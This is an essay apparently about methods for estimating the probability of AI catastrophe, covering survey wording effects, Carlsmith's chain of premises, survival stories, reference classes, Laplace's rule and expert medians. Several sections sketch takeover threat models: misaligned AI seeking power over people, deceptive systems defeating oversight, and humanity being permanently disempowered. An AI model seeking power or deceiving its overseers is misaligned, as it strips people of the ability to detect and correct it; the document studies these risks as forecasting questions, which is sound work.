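The largest known effect of wording on estimates of AI risk comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022. This effect is unrelated to partitions. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the tournament brought together experts on various risks and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range forecasts.

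For comparison, the institute surveyed several hundred college graduates, who first gave their estimates as percentages. The institute then went back to the same people, showed them the probabilities of some unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and had them fill in the X in "1 in X".

| Extinction by 2100 | Median in percentages | Median as "1 in X", after the examples |
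|---|---|---|
| From any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million |
| From AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million |

The median for AI fell by a factor of 600,000. The event, the deadline and the two possible answers were the same both times, so the ignorance prior stayed at 50%.

The institute changed the response format and added the examples at the same time, so this survey can't separate their effects. Some of the drop may come from the format. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) explains that people generally perceive "5%" as less risky than "1 in 20". Someone expressing the same mild worry in both formats would therefore choose a smaller probability for "1 in X", but would be very unlikely to choose one 600,000 times smaller.

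Better evidence that the examples mattered comes from a follow-up in which the institute removed the least likely ones. Several participants then picked the lowest number that remained. Karger isn't sure how to interpret this. These people may be badly calibrated, or they may only want to say that the risk is very low.

The percentages may also be a poor record of what people believe. Karger describes an interview with Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, who said she had to be an optimist about AI causing extinction. When the interviewer asked if that meant zero, she said maybe 15%. The number 15 can feel small on a scale from 0 to 100.

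In the *FAQ*, Grace gives three reasons to doubt that the researchers' 5% would also fall sharply in the other format. First, someone who believes the chance is 0.0001% and wants to write a whole number would write 0% or 1%, not 5%. Second, many researchers gave 10% or 50%, which are hard to explain as clumsy versions of a tiny number. Third, those who had thought a lot about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave estimates similar to the others' or somewhat higher, although they had presumably come across other rare events in their thinking.

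The public survey weakens the argument about whole numbers, because its participants' median estimate for extinction from any cause fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million. The argument from experience is stronger because it concerns AI researchers, but it is limited by the fact that the people who think most about AI risk are likely to be those who were already worried.

In September 2024, Karger said that the institute had not yet tried the second format on superforecasters or experts. Grace wrote in her 2025 *FAQ* that, as far as she knew, researchers had observed the effect only once. A direct test would be easy to run. Half the experts could see the examples and answer in percentages, and the other half could answer as "1 in X" without the examples.

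### Carlsmith's six premises

People can also divide the future into steps, as titotal did with four. If catastrophe requires six conditions, each with a 50% chance given the ones before it, then catastrophe is 1.6% likely, whereas if survival requires six such conditions, catastrophe is 98.4% likely.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith wrote the best-known list of conditions for catastrophe in his 2021 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* The list covers the period up to 2070. AI systems are "misaligned" if they act on aims their designers didn't intend.

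| Premise | Carlsmith's probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that is highly capable, makes plans and understands its strategic situation | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and deploy such AI | 80% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed misaligned systems seek power over people in high-impact ways | 65% |
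| This grows until humanity as a whole permanently loses power | 40% |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5%. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

Each number after the first is a conditional probability, the probability of one claim on the assumption that others are true. The rule for combining them is

P(all six) = P(1) × P(2 given 1) × P(3 given 1 and 2) × … × P(6 given 1 to 5)

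As titotal pointed out to Langosco, this already accounts for any dependence between the steps. The usual mistake is to judge each step by itself and multiply the results. Suppose AI is equally likely to be easy or hard to control. If it is hard, each of six steps toward catastrophe has a 90% chance, and if it is easy, each has a 10% chance. Each step considered alone has a 50% chance, so multiplying gives 1.6%. But the correct answer is the average of 0.9⁶ and 0.1⁶, or 26.6%. Once the first step has happened, AI is probably hard to control, so the second step has an 82% chance.

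A single belief of this kind may well influence people's answers to many steps. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) cites work in which Field identified two camps of experts, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and another that sees it as an uncontrollable agent.

Forecasters have made this mistake about ordinary events too. In August 2015, Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination by listing six stages and giving him a 50% chance of surviving each one. But a candidate who survives the first few stages has shown a strength that makes him likely to survive the rest. Trump won the nomination, although one outcome can't refute a 2% forecast.

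Carlsmith's list doesn't have this fault, since he estimated each premise on the assumption that the earlier ones hold. But it covers only one route to catastrophe. People could also use AI to cause a pandemic, or AI systems could push humanity aside without seeking power. If his six numbers are right, their product is therefore a minimum for the total risk from AI.

Some of the premises are also much stronger claims than others. The third is a disputed claim about a whole field of research, while almost anyone who accepts the first five would accept the sixth. Someone who gives the third premise 50% because they have no idea whether it is true has no reason to give the sixth 50% too. Giving every premise 50% also lets people make the total as low as they like by splitting premises into more steps, since ten steps at 50% each give a total of about 0.1%.

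Dividing probability equally can also give a different answer from the same list of premises. There are seven possible outcomes: the first premise fails, the first holds but the second fails, and so on, up to all six holding. Giving each outcome the same probability makes catastrophe 14.3% likely, about nine times the 1.6% that comes from giving each premise 50%. To reach 14.3% premise by premise, a person could assign 6/7, 5/6, 4/5, 3/4, 2/3 and 1/2 in order, but it is hard to see why someone who knew nothing about the premises would choose those numbers.

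The wording of a single step can matter as much as the number of steps. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that when researchers judged how soon machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, their combined forecast reached 50% in 2047. When they judged every *occupation* instead, it reached 50% in 2116, although the two achievements are nearly the same. Someone who used the survey to estimate a first step with a deadline of 2070 would get more than 50% from the task wording and less than 50% from the occupation wording.

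Steps are more useful for finding out where people disagree. In the project with 22 people, both groups expected AI that outperforms humans in at least 95% of economically relevant kinds of cognitive work by 2100. The sceptics put this at 90% and the worried group at 88%. If catastrophe requires such AI, the sceptics gave it a chance of about 0.1% once the AI exists, while the worried group gave it 28%. Almost all of their disagreement about the risk by 2100 was therefore about what happens after people build the AI. (Karger warns that the groups may have imagined AI systems of different strength.)

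Few estimates of this kind exist for other lists. *The Economics of p(doom)* splits the risk into four components and mentions no expert estimates for any of them. It uses illustrative values instead, and one set gives a result close to LeCun's published figure. Such values can show what someone with a given estimate might believe, but they are not evidence that the estimate is right.

### Soares and the conditions for survival

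Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a safety research group, argued in 2022 that AI ruin is "disjunctive", meaning that any one of many failures would be enough to cause it. He listed things that must go right for humanity to survive. Someone must have a workable plan for using early advanced AI to prevent others from destroying the world. A leading developer must know of the plan and accept it. That developer must be well run and have enough time to build and align the AI, and governments must not get in the way.

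This is Langosco's default-failure picture, written as a list. Even someone who gave each of six such conditions a generous 80% chance would put the probability of ruin at 74%.

Soares's conditions depend on each other too. A developer with a sound plan and plenty of time is probably also well run. With the same dependence as in the example of easy and hard control, six conditions that each have a 50% chance when judged alone would all hold 26.6% of the time, which makes ruin 73.4% likely instead of 98.4%. Accounting for dependence therefore brings the six-step estimates from the two kinds of list much closer together, from 1.6% and 98.4% to 26.6% and 73.4%.

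The argument also requires every condition on the list to be necessary, and that is easier to doubt. If AI progress stalls, nobody needs a plan for using advanced AI. If countries agree to stop building it, survival doesn't depend on how well one developer is run. Soares would say that neither is likely, but the calculation still has to include their probabilities.

If the conditions describe only one route to survival, the product of their probabilities is a minimum for the chance of survival, just as Carlsmith's product is a minimum for the chance of catastrophe. The two lists then no longer contradict each other. With 50% for every step, catastrophe and survival each have a chance of at least 1.6%, so the probability of catastrophe can be anywhere from 1.6% to 98.4%.

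### Four survival stories

The philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne tried to cover all the ways humanity could survive in their 2025 paper *AI Survival Stories*. They start from an argument with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Humanity survives only if one of the premises is false, and each can be false in two ways.

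| Story | Why humanity survives |
|---|---|
| Technical plateau | Scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful |
| Cultural plateau | Humanity bans the research that would make it extremely powerful |
| Alignment | Extremely powerful AI has goals that keep it from destroying humanity |
| Oversight | People reliably detect and disable AI that has the goal of destroying humanity |

Catastrophe requires all four stories to fail. If each has a 50% chance of failing given that the earlier ones failed, the probability of catastrophe is 6.25%, and if each has a 90% chance, it is 65.6%. For catastrophe to be 50% likely, each story must have about an 84% chance of failing, on average.

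The paper is useful because optimists who apply it have to name what they are relying on. A person who puts catastrophe at 1% must be very confident in at least one story or fairly confident in several. If four stories were equally likely to work, each would need a 68% chance of working.

The list is closer to exhaustive than Carlsmith's and Soares's lists, but it still has gaps. A world war or an economic collapse could stop AI progress without a scientific barrier or a ban. Extremely powerful systems might also have the goal of destroying humanity but fail because other AI systems stop them. One could stretch "oversight" to cover this, but the story would then include events in which people don't detect or disable anything.

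The stories are also not independent. If scientific barriers give way quickly, people have less time to agree on a ban or solve alignment, so the later stories become more likely to fail. If alignment fails in a way that produces deceptive systems, oversight gets harder. But early failures that everyone can see might make a ban more likely. The conditional probabilities should reflect these dependencies, and a person who answers 50% four times has probably not considered them.

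The list of four stories is also partition-dependent. The two plateaus could count as a single story, in which AI never becomes extremely powerful. Three stories at 50% each make catastrophe 12.5% likely, up from 6.25% with four. Alternatively, the plateaus could stay separate and oversight could be split into two requirements, detecting dangerous systems and disabling them. If each has a 50% chance, oversight works only 25% of the time, and the probability of catastrophe is 9.4%. Dividing probability equally among the five possible endings (one of the four stories is the first to succeed, or none does) gives catastrophe 20%, which coincidentally matches the ignorance prior for "extremely bad" on the AI Impacts list.

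### Moderating the steps or the total

Someone who builds an estimate from steps can apply humility by shrinking the final number toward the anchor, or by shrinking the probability of each step toward it before multiplying. The table compares the two methods for an anchor of 50% and a weight of 0.5.

| Estimate | Original total | Total moved halfway to 50% | Each step moved halfway to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
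| Carlsmith's six premises | 5.1% | 27.6% | 3.2% |
| Four survival stories, each failing with a probability of 90% | 65.6% | 57.8% | 24% |

With the same anchor and weight, one method raises the estimate from Carlsmith's premises to more than five times its original value, while the other lowers it by more than a third. Both methods lower the estimate from the survival stories, but one still puts the probability of catastrophe above one half and the other puts it at about one in four.

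Moving the probability of each of n steps toward 50% pulls the overall estimate of catastrophe toward 1/2ⁿ, as it did with Alice's four steps. A person who does this has in effect chosen 1/2ⁿ as their anchor, perhaps without noticing. If they had instead listed n conditions for survival, their anchor for catastrophe would have been 1 − 1/2ⁿ.

Someone who doubts a particular premise can reasonably adjust that premise. For example, if they suspect they were too confident that power-seeking systems would defeat humanity, they can lower Carlsmith's fifth probability and leave the others unchanged. But adjusting the six premises can't account for catastrophes that happen by some other route. If a person thinks there is a 5.1% chance that all of Carlsmith's premises hold, and a 4% chance of catastrophe by another route if at least one of them fails, the total is 8.9%.

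## Base rates and the choice of reference class

People mostly estimate the probability of each step in lists like these by intuition. They could instead use a base rate, which requires a set of past cases similar to AI, called a reference class.

In *Intuitive Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1977; the better-known version is from 1979) worked out how to combine a base rate with an intuitive estimate. They had noticed that people who plan a project think about its details and forget how similar projects went. Builders finish on time only if no delivery is late, nobody goes on strike and the weather stays normal. Each problem is unlikely, but the chance of at least one may be large, so it is better to ask how long such buildings usually take.

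Their procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a reference class with outcomes that are known or can be estimated.
2. Find the average outcome in that class.
3. Make an intuitive estimate for the case at hand.
4. Judge how well such estimates predict outcomes, as a correlation between 0 (no better than chance) and 1 (perfect).
5. Move the estimate toward the class average, multiplying its distance from the average by the correlation.

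Suppose a publisher expects a new book to sell 12,000 copies, while books of its kind sell 4,000 on average. The publisher can pick the better seller from any two manuscripts 80% of the time. Kahneman and Tversky convert this into a rough correlation by doubling 0.8 and subtracting 1, which gives 0.6. The corrected forecast is 4,000 + 0.6 × 8,000, or 8,800 copies. This is the shrinkage formula with an anchor of 4,000 and w = 0.4.

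They also suggest a way to check whether the publisher has already moderated the forecast. The publisher estimates what share of similar manuscripts would have been more impressive and what share of similar books sold more than 12,000 copies. If the two shares are about the same, the forecast reflects only how impressive the manuscript was and still needs correcting.

The procedure suits publishing because publishers have sales figures for many books and can compare their own past forecasts with the results. The data therefore provide both the anchor and the weight. Large construction projects have similar records. *The outside view*, by Collins, reports that planners have used Bent Flyvbjerg's database of such projects for the Edinburgh Tram and London's Crossrail. Forecasts of demand for new railways, for example, are typically 51% too high.

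Frequent feedback helps too. When people give a range that they are 98% sure contains some quantity, the true value typically falls outside it more than 25% of the time. Weather forecasters who predict the next day's temperature don't have this problem. Kahneman and Tversky think this is because the forecasters see the same patterns again and again and soon learn what followed.

Nobody gets such feedback about human extinction. Kahneman and Tversky call some problems "essentially unique" because there is little or no relevant record, and one of their examples is predicting when an effective cure for leukaemia will be found. They also caution that nobody had systematically evaluated their procedure.

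### One event, many classes

Even for a book, the forecaster has to choose a reference class, which could be books by the same author, books on the same topic, or all hardcover novels. A broad class gives a more reliable average, but its members may have little in common with the new book. If the author's earlier books sold 15,000 copies on average, using them as the class with the same weight would raise the forecast from 12,000 to 13,200 instead of lowering it.

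Philosophers call this the reference class problem. The logician John Venn described it in the 19th century with the example of a 50-year-old Englishman who has tuberculosis. Englishmen, 50-year-olds and tuberculosis patients have different death rates, so the man's chance of living to 61 depends on which class we choose.

Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that every leading interpretation of probability faces some version of this problem, not just the one that defines probability as frequency. *Reference class problem and probabilities in the individual case* (2023) makes a related point about credences. Even if a probability is someone's degree of belief, that person still has to decide which facts about the world should constrain it.

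### A hundred inventions and a dozen species

Base rates can differ greatly between reference classes. *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* gives one of about 0% and another of about 100%. The first comes from about a hundred major inventions, none of which killed humanity. The second comes from about a dozen successor species, such as *Homo erectus* after *Homo habilis*, each of which Alexander says wiped out its predecessor. AI is a major invention and might also become a more intelligent successor.

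Base rates of exactly 0% or 100% are too extreme for any finite list. A common remedy is Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance that the event will happen in the next case as

(events + 1)/(cases + 2)

For the inventions this is 1/102, or about 1%. For the species, if there were exactly 12, it is 13/14, or about 93%. The last two columns show how the estimates from the opening example change when w is 0.5.

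| Reference class | Events / cases | Laplace's rule | The 90% estimate becomes | The 1% estimate becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major inventions | 0 / 100 | 1% | 45.5% | 1% |
| More intelligent successor species | 12 / 12 | 93% | 91.4% | 46.9% |

With the second class, a person at 90% who tries to be humbler becomes slightly more worried.

Laplace's rule, the formula from the coin example, has a built-in anchor of 50%. The weight on that anchor is about 0.02 for the inventions and 0.14 for the species. The 1% for inventions comes entirely from the anchor, because the observed frequency is zero. If someone decides that nothing in history resembles AI closely enough to count, there are no cases, and the rule gives exactly 50%.

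The rule also assumes, as in the coin example, that every frequency is equally likely beforehand. Arbital's *Laplace's Rule of Succession* questions this assumption for Laplace's own example, the probability that the sun will rise tomorrow. After 5,000 years of sunrises, the rule gives odds of about 1,826,251 to 1. But even someone who knew no astronomy might have thought it especially likely that the sun always rises or never does.

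*J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (Wagenmakers, 2023) discusses adjustments that allow for such laws and fit common sense better. Suppose someone gives 50% credence to the law that no invention can ever end humanity, and spreads the other 50% evenly over all possible frequencies of fatal inventions. After n harmless inventions, the chance that the next one is fatal is 1/(n + 2)², or about 0.01% after a hundred. If the person instead gives 50% to the law that successors always replace their predecessors, a dozen cases of replacement raise the chance that the next successor will do the same to 99.5%. The adjustment therefore moves the two anchors further apart.

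Alexander endorses neither list. But if one were much better drawn than the other, that would be a reason to use its base rate.

The inventions are flawed evidence about AI. Most of them, such as the printing press, had no plausible way of killing everyone, so their record is little evidence about technologies that could. If only five inventions were ever capable of it, Laplace's rule gives 1/7, or 14%, but counting a million patents instead would give about one in a million. The list also treats the outcome of every invention as settled, but nuclear weapons still exist, and the record shows only that they haven't killed everyone so far.

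Alexander's list of species has different flaws. No earlier species designed its successor or had a chance to test it first. Some may have gradually evolved into the next species rather than being killed off by it. Extinction also doesn't require a smarter rival. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) point out in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* that over 99% of all species that ever existed are gone. They add that our own lineage probably drove some other human species to extinction, so the list has some basis.

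The larger problem with using species as the reference class is that the 93% doesn't cover a fixed period, so it is a poor anchor for a question about the next hundred years. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite a median lifespan of about 970,000 years for hominins, the group that includes humans and their extinct relatives. At a constant extinction rate, a species with that median lifespan has about a 0.007% chance of dying out in any given century. AI might well act much faster than evolution, but we can't infer that from fossils.

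Some people who worry about AI use a broader version of this class. Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes the starting points of the two groups in its 22-person project. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The worried group started from the fact that a more intelligent species has often driven less intelligent ones to extinction, as humans did with large mammals on most continents. But elephants, bears and chimpanzees are still here, so the frequency in this class must be lower than in Alexander's.

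### Two hundred thousand years of survival

The record of humanity's survival covers a much longer period than either list. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use it to set an upper bound on the probability of extinction from natural causes, including undiscovered ones.

"An Upper Bound for the Background Rate of Human Extinction" assumes a constant yearly extinction rate, μ, so the probability of surviving t years is e^(−μt). If the rate were 1 in 14,000, a species would have only about a one in a million chance of lasting the 200,000 years that *Homo sapiens* has existed, so the true rate is almost certainly lower. At 1 in 87,000, the chance is 10%, so the true rate is probably below that too. If the record starts with the genus *Homo* about 2 million years ago, the same 10% standard gives a limit of 1 in 870,000.

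These are upper bounds, and the actual rate could be far below them. Over a century, they come to about 0.7%, 0.1% and 0.01%.

Inferring a low natural risk of extinction from humanity's survival requires care, because if humans had died out 50,000 years ago, no one would be here to record it. Perhaps the risk was always high and our ancestors were very lucky.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues test this by adding a second random event, a species becoming able to study its own history. Suppose a species typically goes extinct after 1,000 years but takes a million years on average to develop science. Nearly every such species dies out first. The few that succeed must have developed science unusually early, after about 1,000 years, so they would look back on a short history. Humans' long history is therefore still evidence of low risk. In the simplest version of the model, the correction raises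 the limit from 1 in 87,000 to at most about 1 in 53,000.

The correction can be much larger if science can't develop early. If science always took 195,000 years to develop, every species able to ask the question would have survived at least that long, and we could learn nothing about the risk from our own survival over those years. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find this implausible. Some communities in Africa had art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, over 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia, so humans could perhaps have developed faster than they did.

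The same worry applies more strongly to the list of inventions. A species has to make many inventions before it can build a computer and ask whether AI will kill it, so anyone who asks must have survived them, however dangerous they were.

The natural bound is of little use for estimating the risk from AI, because it covers only dangers that have stayed constant or declined. None of the 200,000 years contained AI systems more capable than people. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues illustrate this limitation with the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, when President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war at between one in three and one in two. If just one in a thousand nuclear wars caused extinction, the extinction risk that year was over four times their most cautious bound. They conclude that human-made risks are probably greater than natural ones, and they list artificial general intelligence as one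 possible source.

The bound is still useful for estimating the risk of extinction from all causes. It shows that the risk from natural causes is small, so almost all of the uncertainty is about what people do.

### Counting years or months

To apply Laplace's rule to a record of survival, an estimator has to divide the time into cases, using years, months or some other unit. For short records, the answer depends on the unit.

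After n periods without an event, the rule gives a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) that the next period also passes without one. If it does, the probability for the one after that is (n + 2)/(n + 3), and so on. Multiplying m of these fractions leaves (n + 1)/(n + m + 1), so the chance of at least one event in the next m periods is

m/(n + m + 1)

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and four years have passed without an AI catastrophe. Under Laplace's rule of succession, the chance of one in the next ten years is 67% (10/15) if we count in years and 71% (120/169) if we count in months.

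In an example from Sevilla and Erdil's *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule* (2022), two seismologists have watched a region for a decade without seeing an earthquake. One treats the decade as a single case and puts the chance of an earthquake in the next decade at 1/3. The other treats it as ten one-year cases and gets 10/21, or 48%. Before seeing any data, the first would have said 1/2 and the second 10/11. Their estimates differ despite the shared evidence because they started from different anchors, which neither chose deliberately.

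Sevilla and Erdil replace Laplace's rule with one that gives the same answer in any unit of time. After T years without an event, the chance of at least one in the next t years is t/(T + t). Laplace's rule approaches this value as its periods get shorter. The physicist J. Richard Gott reached the same formula by assuming that the present is a random moment in the wait for the event. Using the four years since ChatGPT as T, the formula gives a chance of 10/14, or 71%, over the next ten years.

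If the event has happened before, the estimate starts from the kind of prior that Jaynes's method gives, which treats equal ratios as equally likely. This prior works well once there are events to learn from. Based on the last three earthquakes of magnitude 8 or more in Chile, it gives a 62% chance of another within 7.5 years, compared with 76% for Laplace's rule counted in months. Based on 14 earthquakes going back to 1906, it gives 56%, compared with 60% for Laplace's rule counted in years, so the choice of method matters less.

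When no events have been recorded, the same prior implies that the event will never happen. Sevilla and Erdil avoid this by adding one imaginary event to the record. They warn that the addition makes the formula a poor guide when the record is short and there is good reason to expect a long wait. The 71% for AI is a clear example, since it comes from one imaginary catastrophe and four uneventful years.

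Making the formula independent of units also doesn't determine when the record should begin.

| Start of the record | Years without a catastrophe | Chance within the next 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Release of ChatGPT | 4 | 71% |
| Founding of AI as a field, 1956 | 70 | 12.5% |
| First *Homo sapiens* | 200,000 | 0.005% |

Each starting date defines a reference class. The first includes only years with capable chatbots, the second includes years with any AI research, and the third includes years as far back as the Stone Age.

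Another method is to choose the probability for the first period instead of accepting Laplace's 1/2. Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors* explains Tom Davidson's model of this type, which estimates when people will build AGI and treats each calendar year as one attempt. The same method works for catastrophe. If the first year gets a probability of 1/k, the chance of an event in the next m years, after n years without one, is m/(n + m + k − 1). After the four years since ChatGPT, a first-year probability of 1% gives an 8.8% chance of catastrophe within the next ten years, and 0.1% gives a 1% chance. These estimates are more sensible than 71%, but someone has to justify the first-year probability, probably by appealing to another reference class.

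### Three ways to choose a class

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest class for which there are reliable statistics. This often works when one class lies inside another. A doctor with good data on 50-year-olds with tuberculosis should use them rather than data on all 50-year-olds. But the classes of inventions and successors only overlap, and their overlap, inventions more intelligent than their inventors across the board, has no past members. Reichenbach's advice is then to look for a broader class with enough data, which brings back the choice between the two lists.

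One could instead look for cases in which the same causes were at work. This is better than matching by name, since calling AI an "invention" or a "species" doesn't change what it does. But people disagree about which causes matter. Machines are the closest cases if the outcome depends mainly on people's ability to modify or switch off what they build, while the extinct mammals are closer if it depends on competition between agents of unequal intelligence. To choose between them, a person has to judge how AI systems will behave, and they looked for a base rate because they distrusted their judgment about that.

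*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* draws the stronger conclusion that estimating this risk from past cases is unreliable because there is no reference class. It objects only to using such estimates in public policy, not to forecasting as an academic activity.

When there are many outcomes, the data can help choose the reference class. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that making many predictions at once eases the problem, though statistics alone can't solve it for an individual case. A publisher, for example, can check across a thousand books whether the author or the topic predicts sales better. With AI catastrophe, there is only one outcome to predict, and checking against it would come too late to be useful.

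A person who can't choose between the classes might average them. Averaging the estimates from Alexander's two classes gives about 47%. If the inventions are divided into two lists of 50, perhaps tools and weapons, Laplace's rule gives about 2% for each, and the average of the three estimates falls to 32%. The average depends on how people divide up history, much as the ignorance prior depends on how they divide up the future. They could weight the classes unequally, but they would need a reason for the weights.

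*AI Reference Classes* (Freitas Groff, 2023) takes this approach with a wider range of classes. Its estimates of the probability that AGI causes human extinction by 2070 range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how the classes are interpreted and combined, with averages between about 0.03% and 4%. For AGI gaining control of the resources that humans now control, the estimates range from 5% to 60%, with averages of 16% to 26%. Whether one estimates extinction or loss of control can therefore matter as much as the choice of class.

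Freitas Groff concludes that reference classes give a non-speculative reason for concern about AI, but most of them don't support a probability of doom above 50%. That conclusion is useful to the person at 90%, who would end up between 45% and 47% after moving halfway to either average for extinction. The person at 1% would fall to about 0.5% with the lower average and rise to 2.5% with the higher one.

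### Extraordinary claims

Sceptics often say that the end of humanity is an extraordinary claim, so an estimate should start from a very low historical rate and rise only with strong evidence. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's post lists things that have never existed, including AGI, technology that could kill everyone, and supply chains that could run without people. The commenter argues that someone who predicts such a break with the past has the burden of proof.

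Starting with a low estimate makes sense because most predictions of unprecedented events fail, and a person who didn't start low would have to take every new prophecy of doom seriously. Starting low doesn't rule anything out. Someone who begins at 0.1% should reach 10% after seeing evidence that is 111 times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it isn't.

Which claim is extraordinary depends on the reference class. In the project with 22 people, both groups accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about whether it was more extraordinary for AI to kill a species that has lasted hundreds of thousands of years or for that species to survive alongside something smarter than itself. Someone who starts from the 93% for successor species needs evidence about 117 times as likely under survival as under catastrophe to come down to 10%. The commenter's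 list doesn't settle this either, because if AGI has never existed, people have neither been killed by it nor survived it.

Another commenter used a reference class of arguments instead of events, reasoning that long, complex arguments about the future are usually wrong, so people should put little trust in one whose conclusion is extinction. This avoids comparing AI with inventions or species, and forecasters could check it by collecting old arguments and seeing how they turned out. But such a record would mainly measure the chance that an argument is flawed, which is w in the formula from Ord and colleagues. If nine in ten such arguments fail, someone who relies on one should set w at about 0.9, and they still need a probability of catastrophe for the case in which their argument is flawed.

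## Medians of experts and of forecasters

If hundreds of people have estimated the risk, a person who can't settle on a set of similar cases can use the median of those estimates as an anchor. Using the median doesn't require deciding whether AI is more like a printing press or a new species.

Part of the argument for deferring to others is statistical. Suppose each person's estimate equals the right answer plus a random error, and the errors are independent and of similar size. Some estimates will be too high and others too low, so averaging them partly cancels the errors. Averaging n estimates divides the typical error by √n, so averaging 100 makes it a tenth as large.

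Someone who puts the probability of AI catastrophe at 90% has often read much the same arguments as someone who puts it at 5%. The fact that the 90% estimate is their own is no evidence that it is right. If a stranger had given the same estimate, they would count it as one opinion among many.

If everyone is equally reliable, this reasoning also determines w, the weight on the peers' average. A person with n peers should count their own estimate as one of n + 1, so w is n/(n + 1). With one peer, w is 0.5. With 339 peers, w is 0.997, and a person at 90% whose peers average 2% should end at about 2.3%. People still have to decide who their peers are.

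### The restaurant bill

Philosophers mostly discuss disagreements between two people. David Christensen, who also invented the example of Ava, imagines friends splitting a restaurant bill. Two of them work out each person's share in their heads, and one gets $43 and the other $45. They have been equally good at this in the past. Neither has any reason to favour their own answer, so each should consider the two answers about equally likely to be right.

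This is the equal-weight view of peer disagreement. Adam Elga, another philosopher who defended it in 2007, suggests imagining the disagreement before it happens. If a person would have said in advance that they and their friend were equally likely to be right if they disagreed, they should still say so afterwards, because the disagreement itself doesn't show that the friend made the mistake.

Thomas Kelly's main objection is that this rule neglects the evidence behind the estimates. Suppose the evidence about AI supports a 30% probability of catastrophe, and two equally able people misread it, one arriving at 70% and the other at 90%. If they split the difference, both end at 80%, even though their evidence doesn't support that number. If instead one of them reads the evidence correctly and says 30% while the other says 90%, under the equal-weight view both move to 60%, and the person who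 reasoned well gives up the right answer.

Defenders reply that the person at 30% can't tell that they are the one who reasoned well, so both people would think they were following the advice "Keep your estimate if you read the evidence correctly." That reply seems good enough for someone who already doubts their own judgment. But the case of 70% and 90% remains a problem, because two people can follow the equal-weight view perfectly and still be 50 percentage points too high.

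Christensen also considers a friend who says that each share is $450, which is more than the whole bill. Nobody has to give that answer equal weight. Someone who puts the chance of extinction from AI at 90% may think the same of an estimate of one in a million, and the reverse is probably true too. But anyone can check $450 against the bill, whereas people who disagree about AI have no similar check.

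Elga himself doubts that the view requires much compromise in messy disagreements such as the one over abortion. People on opposite sides usually disagree about many related questions, so each side has reason to think the other unreliable on the whole subject and doesn't regard it as a peer. If this applied to AI, each side could ignore the other.

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the most and least worried forecasters agreed surprisingly well on 45 shorter-run indicators, according to a passage that a commenter quoted under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the results. That makes it harder for either side to dismiss the other as generally ignorant about AI. Participants who gave higher estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give higher ones for engineered diseases and nuclear weapons, so the two sides may disagree about how fragile civilization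 is.

In practice, the two sides don't give each other equal weight. The tournament paid people for persuading others, yet few changed their minds. Some participants blamed the format, and one recalled that replies often took more than a week, by which time they had forgotten the details. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project with 22 people lasted eight weeks and included video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it and the median worried participant 31 hours, but the sceptics still ended at 0.12% and the worried group at 20%. If each group had given the other equal weight, both would have ended near 10%.

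### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes what is probably the largest regular source of expert forecasts about AI, a panel of 339 experts from industry, academia and policy known as LEAP. Between May 19 and June 10, 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked panelists how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people within five years. They answered for a slow-progress scenario, in which AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers, and a rapid-progress scenario, in which it can match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. The table gives the median expert's answers.

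| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Anyone using these medians as an anchor first has to estimate how fast AI will progress. If they treat every case other than rapid progress as slow, the anchor for 2100 is 4% when they give rapid progress a 25% chance and 8% when they give it a 75% chance. Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) also gives expert figures that aren't conditional on a scenario, 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050.

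For superforecasters and the general public, the institute's summary of the survey gives medians for a much smaller event, in which AI kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median estimate was 70% among superforecasters, 62% among experts and 35% among the public. The groups could easily be in a different order for a catastrophe that kills 10% of humanity, since that involves about 16 million times as many deaths as the threshold of 50.

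People who work on existential risk give much higher estimates. In February 2026, before a summit for leaders in that field, organisers asked attendees to estimate the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25% and the mean was 34%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%.

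The summit question didn't mention AI, so the 25% covers all causes, including nuclear war and pandemics. Attendees also interpreted disempowerment differently. One put extinction below 10% but thought permanent disempowerment was quite likely and might not make the future bad. Another didn't count it as disempowerment if humanity deliberately hands over control to successors that keep many human values.

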